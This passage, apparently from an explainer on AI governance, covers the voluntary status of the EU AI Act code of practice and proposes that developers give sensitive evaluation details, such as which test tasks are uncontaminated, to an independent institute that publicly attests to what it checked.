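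The code is voluntary, however. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, for example by requesting information or access to a model. The code's phrase "as appropriate" also leaves room for dispute about how much training data an evaluator may see.

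Full disclosure would spoil the clean tasks for testing the next model. McCaslin and colleagues' approach to sensitive details also works here. The developer leaves them out of the public report, gives them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about what it checked. In the 54-task example, the institute could confirm the dates and scores of the 15 clean tasks, while the public report includes only one of them as a sample.
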